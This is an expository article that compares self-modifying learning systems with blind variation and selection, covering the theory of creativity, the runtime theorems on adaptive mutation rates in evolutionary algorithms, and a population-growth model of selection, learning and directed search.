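# Self-Modifying Learning Systems Compared with Blind Variation and Selection

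## Blind variation, selection and changes to the learning procedure

A self-modifying learning system is a computer program that changes how it learns as well as what it has learned. It may tune its own settings, replace the formula by which it updates itself, or rewrite the code that generates its next version. Simpler systems rely on blind variation and selection. They make changes without regard to whether they will help, score the results and keep the best. Biological evolution works like this, and so do evolutionary algorithms, which imitate it.

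An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. It copies some of them with small changes, called mutations, scores the copies and discards the poor ones. Each round is called a generation, and the mutation rate sets how much of each copy changes. The part that scores the copies is the evaluator. It is often a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The part that proposes the changes is the improver. Most of what follows concerns what information the improver has and whether the improver itself can change.

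### What "blind" means

The phrase "blind variation" comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, whose 1960 article discussed blind variation and selective retention in human thought. In his account, a thinker produces trial ideas, a test eliminates some, and the thinker remembers the rest. Campbell believed this process extended far beyond creative thinking. The book chapter *Universal Selection Theory* quotes a passage that calls it "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

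Campbell never defined "blind" precisely. According to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Campbell offered examples and a few criteria, did not require the variations to be random, and later tried to substitute the word "unjustified", which never caught on. Simonton, the theory's most prominent advocate among psychologists, himself equated blind with random, a change he now calls unwarranted.

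A search can be blind without being random. Someone who tries 000, then 001, then 002 on a combination lock follows a fixed order, but the search is blind because the order reflects no knowledge of where the right number lies. A choice can also be random without being blind, as when a doctor picks at random among three drugs that all treat the disease.

Blind changes do not have to be equally likely. Many evolutionary algorithms make small mutations more often than large ones, and every child resembles a parent that earlier selection has already improved. The variation is still blind because the algorithm changes the parent without regard to which changes would raise the score. One way to check is to imagine reversing the evaluator's scores, so that good becomes bad. Given the same parent and settings, a blind mutator would produce the same spread of children as before, while an improver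 that knew about the reversal would produce a different one.

Simonton measures how "sighted" an idea is as *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*, where *p* is the probability that the idea comes up at once, *u* is its eventual usefulness, and *v* is how far the thinker knew that usefulness beforehand. Each variable ranges from 0 to 1. An idea that was unlikely to come up (*p* = 0.1), turned out well (*u* = 0.9) and rested on an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5) has a sightedness of only 0.045. Blindness is therefore a matter of degree, and an idea that rests on a good hunch can still be mostly blind.

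The formula fits machines less well. It multiplies by usefulness, so an expert's confident but wrong proposal scores zero, the same as a coin toss. To compare two improvers, it makes more sense to ask what knowledge went into a proposal before anyone tested it. Defining "blind" this way also keeps the comparison testable. *Universal Selection Theory* acknowledges that some statements of the theory may be true by definition and so impossible to disprove. If every real discovery counted as blind simply because it was a discovery, no experiment could compare blind search with informed search.

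### What a system can change

An automatic improver might work on a program that plans delivery routes, using a benchmark of past delivery days to score it. The smallest change it can make is to the current solution, the route planner itself. At the next level, it can change numerical settings of the search, such as the mutation rate. Researchers call this parameter control when it happens during a run. At a deeper level, it can change the update rule, the formula a learning system uses to adjust its internal numbers, or weights, after each batch of experience. This replaces the formula rather than adjusting a setting within it.

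The next part is the code that proposes changes. A system that edits this code alters which kinds of planner it will try. The last part is the rule that accepts changes, such as "keep any planner that shortens the routes on at least 60 of 100 test days". Changing this rule has the most far-reaching effects because every other change has to pass it. A bad proposer wastes tests, but with a bad acceptance rule the system can keep harmful changes and count them as improvements.

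Only the first of these leaves the learning procedure unchanged. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It classifies the checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959 as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one, because its play improved while its learning algorithm stayed the same. The survey sorts current systems by component: the model's weights, instructions, memory, tools, or all the code around the model together. The same kind of component can fall into different categories in the list above. For example, instructions for planning routes belong to the current solution, but instructions for proposing better planners belong to the improver.

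Giving a learning system more resources is different from changing the system itself. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that alter a model's state from methods that improve its answers through extra computation and typically have no lasting effect on the model. Yampolskiy (2015) makes a similar point about hardware in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, arguing that a program runs better with more memory but does not become better at improving itself.

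A far-reaching change does not necessarily lead to another, even in a system that rewrites itself. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. In a hypothetical case, the first pass might speed it up by 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain.

### Two questions that often run together

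The contrast between self-modification and blind variation combines two distinctions. Proposals may be blind or informed, and the improver may stay fixed for the whole run or modify itself.

Informed proposals now come mostly from language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, usually including computer code, to predict what comes next. It can write or edit code on request. An agent is a language model running inside a harness, which is code that gives the model tools and memory and lets it carry out a task over many steps.

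| | Improver stays fixed | Improver modifies itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposals are blind** | An evolutionary algorithm with a fixed mutation rate | An evolutionary algorithm that adapts its mutation rate |
| **Proposals are informed** | A language model proposing edits under fixed instructions | An agent that rewrites its own proposing code |

All four cells have existing examples, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions most of them in passing. Evolutionary computation has a long literature on adjusting mutation rates. FunSearch uses AI to generate programs, scores them and keeps the better ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code and tests the result, belongs in the bottom right. Lo and Zhao also cite autoconstructive evolution, in which the mechanisms of reproduction and variation themselves evolve inside the individuals. It belongs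 in the top right and shows that a system can rebuild its improver quite deeply without any insight into what will work.

Yampolskiy draws a related distinction among programs that repeatedly improve themselves. Some would find improvements by brute force, searching through possible programs. He includes in this group the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Other programs would engineer and test a replacement, using something like scientific competence.

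The popular comparison runs diagonally, from the top left cell to the bottom right, so it changes two things at once. If an agent that rewrites its own proposing code beats an evolutionary algorithm with a fixed mutation rate, the result doesn't show which difference was responsible. A language model with fixed instructions might have done just as well. To learn what self-modification adds, an experimenter has to stay within one row and change only the column.

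The table's rows and columns are not perfectly distinct. A search that adapts its mutation rate learns something about how large useful changes tend to be, even if it learns nothing about their direction. If it starts to learn directions as well, it moves toward the informed row. The columns overlap because the formula that adapts the mutation rate may never change, and every self-modifying system has a fixed part like this at its lowest level. "Modifies itself" can therefore only mean that some part of the improver is different at the end of the run than at the start. A language model that only reads the scores of its earlier edits is better described as a fixed improver with new data, but it counts as self-modifying once it rewrites the standing instructions that govern its later proposals.

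### The case of a language model's edit

A language model's edits draw on its training data, which includes code that people wrote, tested and kept. If asked to speed up the route planner, it may well suggest storing the distances between addresses instead of recalculating them each time, as programmers have done for decades. *The Principle of Blind Variation* describes the same thing in people. They don't tackle practical problems by trying things at random, but the expectations that guide them came from earlier trial and error, with the successes and failures held in memory. On this view, an informed guess, whether a person's or a model's, relies on the stored results of earlier blind search.

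Now suppose the planner contains a number for how long vans should wait at a depot that opened last week. No past code records the right value, so the value the model proposes will be a guess, written as fluently as the rest of the edit. One edit can therefore be informed in one place and blind in the next, and its wording gives little sign of which parts are guesses. Randomness doesn't identify them either, since language models commonly choose words partly by chance whether or not the edit is informed.

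Measurement is a better way than argument to decide whether a model's edits are blind. For one program and one evaluator, the test compares the share of the model's edits that raise the score with the share of random edits of similar size that do. If the model succeeds once in 5 attempts and random editing once in 1,000, the model is informed about this task. If the shares are equal, it is effectively blind on this task, however much code it has seen. It could even do worse than chance if habits from old code mislead it in a new setting. The bottom row of the table therefore describes a system on a particular task. A language model might start a run well inside that row and move up the table as it uses up the changes that past code suggests, but experiments would have to show whether this happens in practice.

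### Early predictions

The idea that machines might improve machines predates any system able to do it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued in the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ren and colleagues point out that Good supplied no algorithm. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO represented its own problem-solving rules as objects that it could modify and test. But it relied heavily on its user to judge the output and prune bad rules, so it is a doubtful case of a machine improving alone. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work made the learning procedure itself the object of search, using evolutionary processes that could optimize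 both the solutions and the procedures generating them. (Schmidhuber co-authored the survey that gives this account.) In the table's terms, this early scheme for self-modification still drew on variation and selection.

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin made the prediction about speed in *Artificial Life* (1990), an essay that appeared in a book the following year. They expected artificial organisms to emerge within fifty to a hundred years and to evolve extremely fast. Their evidence was human culture, which had gone from the emergence of language to moon landings in perhaps fifty thousand years, a short time by the standards of biological evolution. They argued that culture changes faster because people directly pass on what they have learned and innovate by "conscious design rather than random guessing". They applied the same argument to artificial life, where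 humans would at first redesign the organisms and the organisms might later redesign themselves. They added that designers must be able to anticipate what a change to the genome will do, so the forecast depends on informed proposals and not on self-modification alone. The analogy with culture is also loose, partly because ideas can spread within a single lifetime, which would make culture change faster than genes even if every new idea were a random guess.

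### Four meanings of "faster"

Farmer and Belin framed their prediction in years, while Lo and Zhao, who set out to quantify that prediction, count generations. Both units are valid, but a method that improves faster than another per generation may improve more slowly per year. Four measures are in common use: improvement per generation, per test, per unit of compute and per hour of elapsed time.

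An invented example shows how much they can differ. Two methods must each raise a benchmark score by 10 points. The blind search tests 1,000 variants per generation and gains 1 point, while the language model tests 4 edits and gains half a point. Each test uses 1 unit of compute and takes 6 minutes. Making a mutation takes almost no compute, whereas writing each of the model's edits takes 200 units. The blind search has 100 machines, so each generation needs ten batches and takes one hour. The model writes its 4 edits in parallel in 9 minutes and then tests them in parallel, so each generation takes 15 minutes.

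| To gain 10 points | Blind search | Language model | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | 10 | 20 | Blind search |
| Tests | 10,000 | 80 | Language model |
| Units of compute | 10,000 | 16,080 | Blind search |
| Hours | 10 | 5 | Language model |

The winner alternates from row to row, and small changes in the circumstances would change it again. With 1,000 machines instead of 100, the blind search finishes in one hour and wins the last row as well. If each test takes 2 units of compute instead of 1, the blind search needs 20,000 units and the model needs 16,160, so the model wins the third row. Using knowledge to reduce the number of tests is worthwhile when each test takes a lot of resources, but running many blind tests may be enough when each takes few.

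A real project can use a huge amount of compute in little clock time. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that roughly 10,000 agents, working in parallel, had reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in fluid mathematics, in about 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent.

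Self-modification also uses up tests before it brings any benefit. Suppose the language model in the example uses 60 tests to improve its own instructions, which doubles its later gain per generation and so reduces the tests it needs per point from 8 to 4. A gain of 10 points then takes 100 tests in total, compared with 80 for the version that didn't modify itself. A gain of 20 points takes 140 compared with 160, and the totals are equal at 15 points. Whether an experiment shows self-modification slowing a system down or speeding it up can therefore depend on how long the experiment runs, even when the systems are the same.

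## Theorems on evolutionary search that adjusts its own settings

Parameter control, such as adjusting the mutation rate during a run, has the best-developed mathematics of any form of self-modification. The mutations can stay blind even when the rate changes, so many of the theorems compare two systems that differ only in whether the improver changes. Most of the theorems measure speed by the number of tests.

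### The (1+1) EA and two test problems

The simplest evolutionary algorithm is called the (1+1) EA because it keeps one parent and makes one child in each generation. It starts with a random string of *n* bits, each zero or one. In each generation it copies the string, then flips each bit of the copy independently with a small probability *p*, called the mutation rate. This rate is usually 1/*n*, which flips one bit per copy on average. If the copy scores at least as well as the parent, it replaces the parent.

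Theorists study this algorithm on artificial problems with known answers, because they can then calculate how long the search will take. OneMax scores a string of zeros and ones by the number of ones in it. LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero. The string 11011111 therefore scores 7 on OneMax but 2 on LeadingOnes. The best string for both problems is all ones, but the algorithm isn't given that information. A correct bit raises the OneMax score immediately but counts towards the LeadingOnes score only when every bit before it is also correct.

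### What a changing mutation rate saves on LeadingOnes

Suppose the current string has *j* leading ones. A child improves on it only if the first *j* bits stay as they are and the next bit flips, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ʲ. A higher rate makes the needed flip more likely, but also raises the chance of flipping one of the *j* correct bits. The probability of improvement is highest at *p* = 1/(*j* + 1). This rate falls from 1 when the first bit is wrong to 1/*n* when only the last bit is wrong.

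The average wait for an improvement is one divided by this probability. The search has to wait at only about half of the *n* levels, because the bits beyond the first zero are still random and each has an even chance of being right already. Adding up half of all the waits gives the expected total. For a fixed rate it comes to

(1/(2*p*²)) × [(1 − *p*)¹⁻ⁿ − (1 − *p*)].

Böttcher, Doerr and Neumann (2010), in *Optimal fixed and adaptive mutation rates for the LeadingOnes problem*, proved this formula and a matching one for rates that change with the score. The last column below gives the value of each for a string of 100 bits.

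| Mutation rate | Expected tests, large *n* | Expected tests, *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed rate, 1/*n* | 0.86 *n*² | 8,573 |
| Best fixed rate, about 1.59/*n* | 0.77 *n*² | 7,721 |
| Best changing rate, 1/(*j* + 1) | 0.68 *n*² | 6,795 |

The changing rate takes 12 percent less time than the best fixed rate and 21 percent less than the standard one. The paper reports a 16 percent saving from replacing the standard rate with the best fixed one, but its own constants give about 10. This result was the first proof that an adaptive mutation rate speeds up an evolutionary algorithm. The saving is a constant factor, so doubling the length of the string still quadruples the time.

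The saving is small because the best rate changes most early in the climb, when each improvement takes few tests. With 10 leading ones out of 100, the next improvement takes about 29 tests under the changing rate and 74 under the best fixed rate. With 99 leading ones, it takes 270 and 307 respectively. Under the changing rate, three quarters of all the tests occur in the second half of the climb, where the ideal rate only falls from 1/51 to 1/100, so a fixed rate can stay fairly close to it.

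People derived the rate 1/(*j* + 1) by solving the problem mathematically, but a practical program would have to find the rate for itself. It can use the fact that, at the ideal rate, the chance that a child is no worse than its parent stays near 1/*e*, or 37 percent, for all but the lowest scores. *Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates with Provably Optimal Success Rules* (Doerr, Doerr and Lengler, 2019) analyzes a rule that raises the mutation rate after each success, meaning a child no worse than its parent, and lowers it after each failure. The two adjustment factors are set to cancel out at a chosen success rate. With a target of 1/*e* and very small adjustments, the algorithm matches the 0.68 *n*² of the ideal schedule, apart from lower-order terms. With the much more famous target of one in five, the paper's formula gives 0.78 *n*², slightly worse than the best fixed rate. The second figure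 is only an upper bound, though Doerr and colleagues believe that their bounds are tight. If so, a self-adjusting rule with the wrong target can lose the entire benefit of adapting the rate.

A better fixed design can also beat an adaptive one. At the standard rate, about 37 percent of children are exact copies of their parents, and testing them gains nothing. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) considers a version that flips one random bit whenever mutation would have flipped none. With a fixed rate of 1/*n*, this version needs only about 0.52 *n*² tests, fewer than the original algorithm needs with the ideal changing rate. Adaptation helps further once the algorithm avoids such copies. For a self-adjusting version that always flips at least one bit, Doerr and colleagues found numerically that about 0.40 *n*² tests are needed for strings of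 10,000 bits.

### How much evidence an adjustment needs

A program that adjusts its settings based on results needs a rule for how many results to collect before each adjustment. Doerr, Oliveto and Warwicker (2026) study this in *Selection Hyper-heuristics Can Automatically Adjust the Learning Period* for hyper-heuristics, which switch between several simple search methods during a run. In the simplest case, one method flips exactly one random bit and the other flips exactly two. On LeadingOnes, flipping two bits works better until the score reaches half its maximum, and flipping one works better after that.

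Several early hyper-heuristics judged a method only by its latest attempt. They needed about 0.55 *n*² tests, the same as choosing a method at random each time. A program that always flips one bit needs only 0.5 *n*², so self-adjustment made the search slower in this case. Even the better method fails on nearly every attempt, so a single failure gives almost no information about which method to use.

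Giving each method a longer trial, or learning period, solves this problem. The period must be long enough for the better method to succeed and short enough for the worse one to fail. With a suitable length, the program achieves the best time possible with these two methods, about 0.42 *n*² as calculated from the improvement probabilities. But the suitable length depends on the problem, so the user has another setting to choose.

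In the 2026 paper, the program also adjusts the learning period. A method passes its trial if it produces a set number of improvements, σ, within the period. After a pass, the program keeps the method and shortens the period slightly. After a fail, it lengthens the period by a larger factor and picks a method at random. The two factors balance when there is about one fail for every σ passes. Doerr and colleagues prove that this program also reaches the best possible time, apart from lower-order terms. A person still has to choose σ, but in their experiments the program beat the best fixed learning period for every value of σ they tried. The choice of σ therefore seems to matter less than the choice of a fixed learning period, at least on this problem.

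### When adjustment changes the order of growth

On OneMax, adapting the mutation rate gains very little. When one bit out of 100 is still wrong, a child has to flip that bit and ideally no other, and the wait for an improvement gets longer as fewer wrong bits remain. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) points out that the run spends nearly all its time on the last few score levels, so the setting that suits those levels is close to ideal throughout. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (Doerr and Doerr, 2018), a survey of the field, puts the advantage of varying the number of flips optimally over always flipping one bit at about 2 percent for strings of up to 10,000 bits.

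The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm, which is more elaborate, gives a very different result on the same problem. Its main setting, λ, controls how much effort goes into each generation. The algorithm first makes λ mutants of the parent, each with the same number of flipped bits, about λ on average, and picks the best one. The flips in that mutant have probably broken many correct bits, but they may also have repaired a wrong one. The algorithm then makes λ children by crossover, taking each bit from the mutant with probability 1/λ and otherwise from the parent. A typical child therefore inherits about one of the mutant's changes, and with luck one child inherits the repair and none of the damage. The best child replaces the parent if it is no worse.

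The best λ is roughly √(*n*/*d*), where *n* is the length of the string and *d* is the number of bits still wrong. For a string of 10,000 bits, it is 2 when 2,500 bits are wrong, 10 when 100 are wrong and 100 when only one is wrong. A fixed λ wastes tests near the end if it is small, because most mutants contain no repair, and at the start if it is large, because a few mutants would have been enough. If λ follows the ideal curve, each improvement takes a number of tests proportional to √(*n*/*d*). The sum of √(*n*/*d*) over every *d* from 1 to *n* is about 2*n*, so the total time grows only in proportion to *n*.

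Doerr and Doerr (2015), in *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment*, proved that a simple rule achieves this linear growth without using *d*. After a generation that improves the score, the algorithm divides λ by a constant *F*. After any other generation, it multiplies λ by the fourth root of *F*. One success and four failures leave λ unchanged, so this is a one-fifth rule. With any fixed λ, the time grows faster than *n*. Their result was the first proof for a discrete problem that a self-adjusting setting can beat every fixed one by more than a constant factor.

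The practical advantage is modest. The best fixed λ is slower than the self-adjusting one by a factor that grows roughly like the square root of log *n*. For a million bits, that factor is only about 2, ignoring constants that the proof leaves open. According to the 2026 paper by Doerr and colleagues, this genetic algorithm was slower in experiments on OneMax than flipping one bit at a time, for strings of up to 5,000 bits.

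The rule also has settings of its own, and some values work badly. Once λ is large, a generation succeeds at most about 31 percent of the time, so a rule that aimed for one success in two would keep raising λ indefinitely. An *F* of 2.25 or more can make the expected time exponential in *n*, because a short run of failures pushes λ so high that the next few generations take longer than the whole search should have. *F* = 1.5 is a common choice.

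The size of the gain thus depends on how far the best setting moves during the stages that use a substantial share of the search's tests. A version of OneMax where each position holds one of *r* values instead of a bit shows the same pattern. The search needs large jumps at first and steps of size 1 at the end, and adapting the step size beats every fixed step size by a factor of at least log *r*, according to the survey by Doerr and Doerr.

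The other case is BinVal, which reads the string as a binary number, so that each bit outweighs all the bits after it combined. Someone who needs only a good approximation can stop once the first *k* bits are right. With the standard rate on a string of a million bits, only about one child in 100,000 changes any of the first 10 bits. Kötzing and Sander (2026), in *Anytime Analysis on BinVal*, show that the (1+1) EA with this rate takes time proportional to *n* log *k* to fix the first *k* bits, while a self-adjusting version takes barely more than *k*, however long the string is. This holds for every *k* that is small compared with *n*, and the algorithm doesn't need to know *k*. They also cite earlier work in which a preset schedule of rates, with no feedback from the search, does at least as well on this problem. Part of the gain from self-adjustment may therefore come from trying different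 rates.

Adjustment sometimes improves one measure of speed but not another. If an algorithm doubles its number of children after every failed generation and halves it after every success, the number of generations it needs on LeadingOnes grows in proportion to *n*, but the number of tests still grows like *n*². The change therefore saves time mainly when many machines can test children in parallel.

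An algorithm can also adjust its mutation rate without an explicit rule. In self-adaptation, each candidate carries its own mutation rate, which mutates and passes to its children along with the rest of the string, so rates that produce good children spread. *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems* (2020) proves that on a version of LeadingOnes with a hidden parameter, such an algorithm is as fast, up to a constant factor, as one that knows the parameter. On other problems self-adaptation can fail, for instance when step sizes shrink too early and the search gets stuck.

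### Step sizes in continuous problems

Adapting the settings is nearly essential when the candidates consist of real numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part. The evolutionary algorithms for these problems are called evolution strategies, and researchers have recently applied them to language models. They mutate a candidate by adding a random amount to each number, and the step size sets how large those amounts tend to be. The standard test problem is to minimize the sphere function, which is the sum of the squares of *n* numbers. Its value depends only on the distance from the optimum, where all the numbers are zero.

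Suppose each child is a random point within a fixed distance of 1 from its parent. Once the parent is within distance 1/2 of the optimum, the better points form a ball whose radius is the remaining distance, *r*, and the child has a chance of *r*ⁿ of landing in it. With ten numbers (*n* = 10), that chance is about 1 in 1,000 at distance 1/2, 1 in a million at distance 1/4 and 1 in a billion at distance 1/8. The search can still improve, but each halving of the distance takes about a thousand times as long as the one before.

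If the limit shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, the search has the same chance of the same proportional gain at distance 1/8 as at distance 1/2. Each halving of the distance therefore takes the same number of tests. Ten halvings bring the search about a thousand times closer and take ten times as many tests as one halving.

A program can adjust its step size by counting its successes, even though it can't measure its distance from an optimum it hasn't found. Tiny steps succeed almost half the time but gain almost nothing, while huge steps gain a lot when they succeed but rarely do. The German engineer Ingo Rechenberg calculated that progress on the sphere function is fastest when about one step in five succeeds. His one-fifth success rule, which two other groups discovered independently around the same time, increases the step size when successes are more frequent than that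 and decreases it when they are rarer. On the sphere, this keeps the step size roughly proportional to the distance from the optimum. Settings that change during a run have been standard in continuous optimization since the early 1970s.

A single step size suits the sphere because every direction is alike. Many real problems are more like a long, narrow valley, where a useful step along the valley may be a thousand times longer than one across it. A single step size has to be short enough for the narrow direction, so progress along the valley is very slow. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) handles this by adapting the shape of the mutations as well as their size. Lo and Zhao cite a 2001 paper by its developers, Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier, as part of the long effort to make search adjust its own settings.

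In each generation, CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped cloud and ranks them by score. It moves the center of the cloud toward the better ones and stretches the cloud along directions in which recent steps have succeeded, so its proposals are no longer entirely blind. A separate mechanism changes the cloud's overall size. The covariance matrix, a table of numbers, describes the cloud's shape and has 55 distinct entries for ten variables. Learning these entries takes many more tests than learning one step size, so the benefit comes later in the run.

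### The ceiling on learning from comparisons

Many of these algorithms use the scores only to compare two candidates. This limits their speed, however well they tune themselves. If the target is an unknown string of *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ possibilities, and a yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of those that remain. Finding the target therefore takes at least about *n* comparisons. The 2015 paper by Doerr and Doerr uses this argument to show that no scheme for choosing λ from comparisons alone could run faster than linear time on OneMax. It credits the general form of the result to a 2006 paper by Olivier Teytaud and Sylvain Gelly.

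The same counting argument applies to continuous problems. Locating ten numbers between 0 and 1 to the nearest thousandth means choosing among 1,000¹⁰ possibilities, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰, so it takes about 100 comparisons. Halving the error in all ten numbers takes at least 10 more, and so does the next halving. A search that relies on comparisons can therefore converge at a steady rate at best. Adapting the step size achieves a steady rate, and further tuning can only improve that rate, in this example to at most one halving per 10 comparisons.

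Most searches run far below the limit. A comparison yields a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If one child in five succeeds, each comparison yields about 0.72 bits on average, and if one in a hundred succeeds, it yields about 0.08. On LeadingOnes with 100 bits, the algorithm needs 6,795 tests even at the ideal mutation rate, compared with a minimum of about 100. No choice of rate can remove that gap, because the algorithm still picks which bits to flip without regard to their position.

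The limit applies only to methods whose sole feedback is which candidate is better. A full OneMax score for a 100-bit string has 101 possible values, so it can convey up to 6.7 bits of information. An error message that identifies the faulty line of a program can convey much more. An improver that uses such information could exceed the limit for comparisons without changing its own settings.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

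In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published theorems showing that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, which seems to make looking for better methods pointless. The theorems also cover methods that adjust their own settings, so losses on some problems must exactly offset their gains on others.

For example, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1. There are eight ways to assign the scores. If a test shows that A scores 1, four of the eight remain possible. B scores 1 in two of those four, and so does C, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The same is true with any number of candidates and possible scores.

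The theorems assume that the set of candidates is finite, that every assignment of scores is equally likely, and that only tests of new candidates count. Real problems violate the second assumption. For 100-bit strings, almost every possible assignment is a list of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated numbers, which no computer could store. The problems people want to solve usually have a scoring rule short enough to write down, and similar candidates tend to get similar scores. For example, if changing one line of a route planner usually changes its results only a little, then trying small changes to a good planner is a sensible way to look for a better one.

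Adaptation may therefore help on real problems, but the theorems' failure to apply doesn't guarantee that a particular rule will help. The survey by Doerr and Doerr describes an artificial problem on which a mutation rate that cycles from low to high finds the optimum reasonably fast, while the (1+1) EA with the standard fixed rate takes longer than any polynomial in *n*. Its creators also constructed a problem on which the cycling rate is much slower. *The 1/5-th Rule with Rollbacks* (2019) finds that the one-fifth rule can harm the performance of the (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm on problems where a better score doesn't reliably mean that the optimum is closer. Slowing the rule down reduced the harm in experiments and kept the linear time on OneMax.

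## A growth model of selection, inherited learning and self-directed search

Most theorems on parameter control measure time in tests, but Lo and Zhao measure it in generations of a growing population. They change the population's environment and calculate how soon it recovers its lost growth. They do this for selection alone, for selection with learning that parents pass on, and for a version in which individuals also search among variants of their own behavior.

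### Two actions and a shared environment

The setup comes from *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011). Each individual lives for one generation and chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*. All individuals in a generation face the same environment, which is in one of two states. In the first state, individuals who chose *a* have *m* offspring each and the others have none. In the second, the reverse is true. The first state occurs with probability *p* in each generation, independently of earlier generations. Each individual chooses *a* with probability *f*, which its offspring inherit.

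Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *m* is 3. An individual that always chooses *a* has 1.8 offspring on average, more than with any other behavior. But if everyone does this, the first bad generation wipes out the population. A population that chooses *a* 60 percent of the time averages only 1.56 offspring per individual, but it multiplies by 1.8 in good generations and by 1.2 in bad ones. Over many generations it grows by about 53 percent per generation, the best any behavior can do. In this setup the best *f* always equals *p*. This result, called probability matching, depends on the shared environment. If each individual's luck were independent of everyone else's, always choosing *a* would produce the fastest growth.

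Because populations multiply, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor. Growth regret is the amount by which a behavior falls short of the best possible value:

R = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)),

where log is the natural logarithm. In information theory this quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities, here those of the environment and those of the behavior. A gambler who divides bets according to the wrong odds loses growth in the same way. Regret is zero only when *f* equals *p*, and close to that point it rises with the square of the gap, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. A population with *f* = 0.4 when *p* = 0.6 has a regret of 0.081 and grows by about 41 percent per generation instead of 53. In a mixed population, only the average behavior matters.

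### The three mechanisms and their rates

At the start, *p* changes permanently from an old value to a new one. A small share of the population happens to already behave in the way that is now best. Lo and Zhao call these individuals and their descendants the adapted lineage. Everyone else belongs to the maladapted lineage and still behaves in the old way.

In the first mechanism, which they call Darwinian, neither lineage changes its behavior, and the population improves only because the adapted lineage has more descendants. In the second, called Lamarckian after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals acquire better behavior during their lives and their offspring inherit it. Darwin did not exclude this kind of inheritance. Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, trace its exclusion to his later followers,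 notably August Weismann, and mention human culture as a long-known example of acquired traits passing between generations.

In the third mechanism, called agent-directed evolution, each generation of the maladapted lineage makes *n* variants of its behavior. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining gap to the new optimum, between zero and a maximum ρ. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the optimum, and learning then closes some of the gap that is left.

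| Mechanism | What happens to the maladapted lineage | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The adapted lineage outgrows it | 2Δ |
| Lamarckian | Learning closes a fraction λ of the gap per generation | −2 log(1 − λ) |
| Agent-directed | The best of *n* variants closes part of the gap, then learning closes a fraction λ of the rest | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ) |

A rate of κ means regret eventually shrinks by a factor of e^κ per generation. Δ is the regret of the old behavior in the new environment, and also the adapted lineage's growth advantage. Gₙ(ρ) is the average of −log(1 − ρ*U*), where *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, so it measures how much the best variant typically contributes. The twos appear because regret depends on the square of the gap.

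Search can only add to learning in this model, so the third rate is always higher than the second. The second is higher than the first only when λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). Below that value, learning closes the gap more slowly than the adapted lineage would have taken over.

### From 145 generations to six

Lo and Zhao work through a case in which *p* rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and one individual in 10,000 is already adapted. Learning closes a tenth of the gap in each generation (λ = 0.10), above the required 0.078. The agent tries one variant per generation, and a variant can close at most half the gap (ρ = 0.5). The three rates are 0.162, 0.211 and 0.824. In 200,000 simulated histories, regret fell to one percent of its starting value in an average of about 145 generations under selection alone, 22 with inherited learning and 6.2 with search as well.

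Selection took so long because the good behavior was rare at the start. The rates alone do not explain the delay, since 0.162 is not far below 0.211. Each generation in the first state multiplies the ratio of adapted to maladapted individuals by 1.5, and each generation in the second state divides it by 1.5. To bring regret down to one percent, the adapted lineage needs 29 more generations in the first state than in the second. Since 60 percent of generations are in the first state, that surplus grows by one every five generations on average, so reaching 29 takes about 145 generations. The first 114 or so raise the adapted share from 1 in 10,000 to about half, and starting ten times rarer would add another 28. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty.

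If half the population were adapted from the start, selection alone would need about 40 generations, while inherited learning would still need about 20. Learners aren't delayed when adapted individuals start out rare, because they improve themselves and don't have to wait for a rare lineage to replace them. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Kobayashi, 2021) reports a compatible result from a different model, in which agents learn from information passed down by their ancestors. This learning speeds up natural selection even if the agents never communicate with one another.

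Slow learning can be worse than none. With λ = 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reach one percent, compared with 145 for the population that doesn't learn. As the maladapted lineage slowly improves, the adapted lineage loses its advantage before it can spread, so learning weakens selection while adapting the population only slowly.

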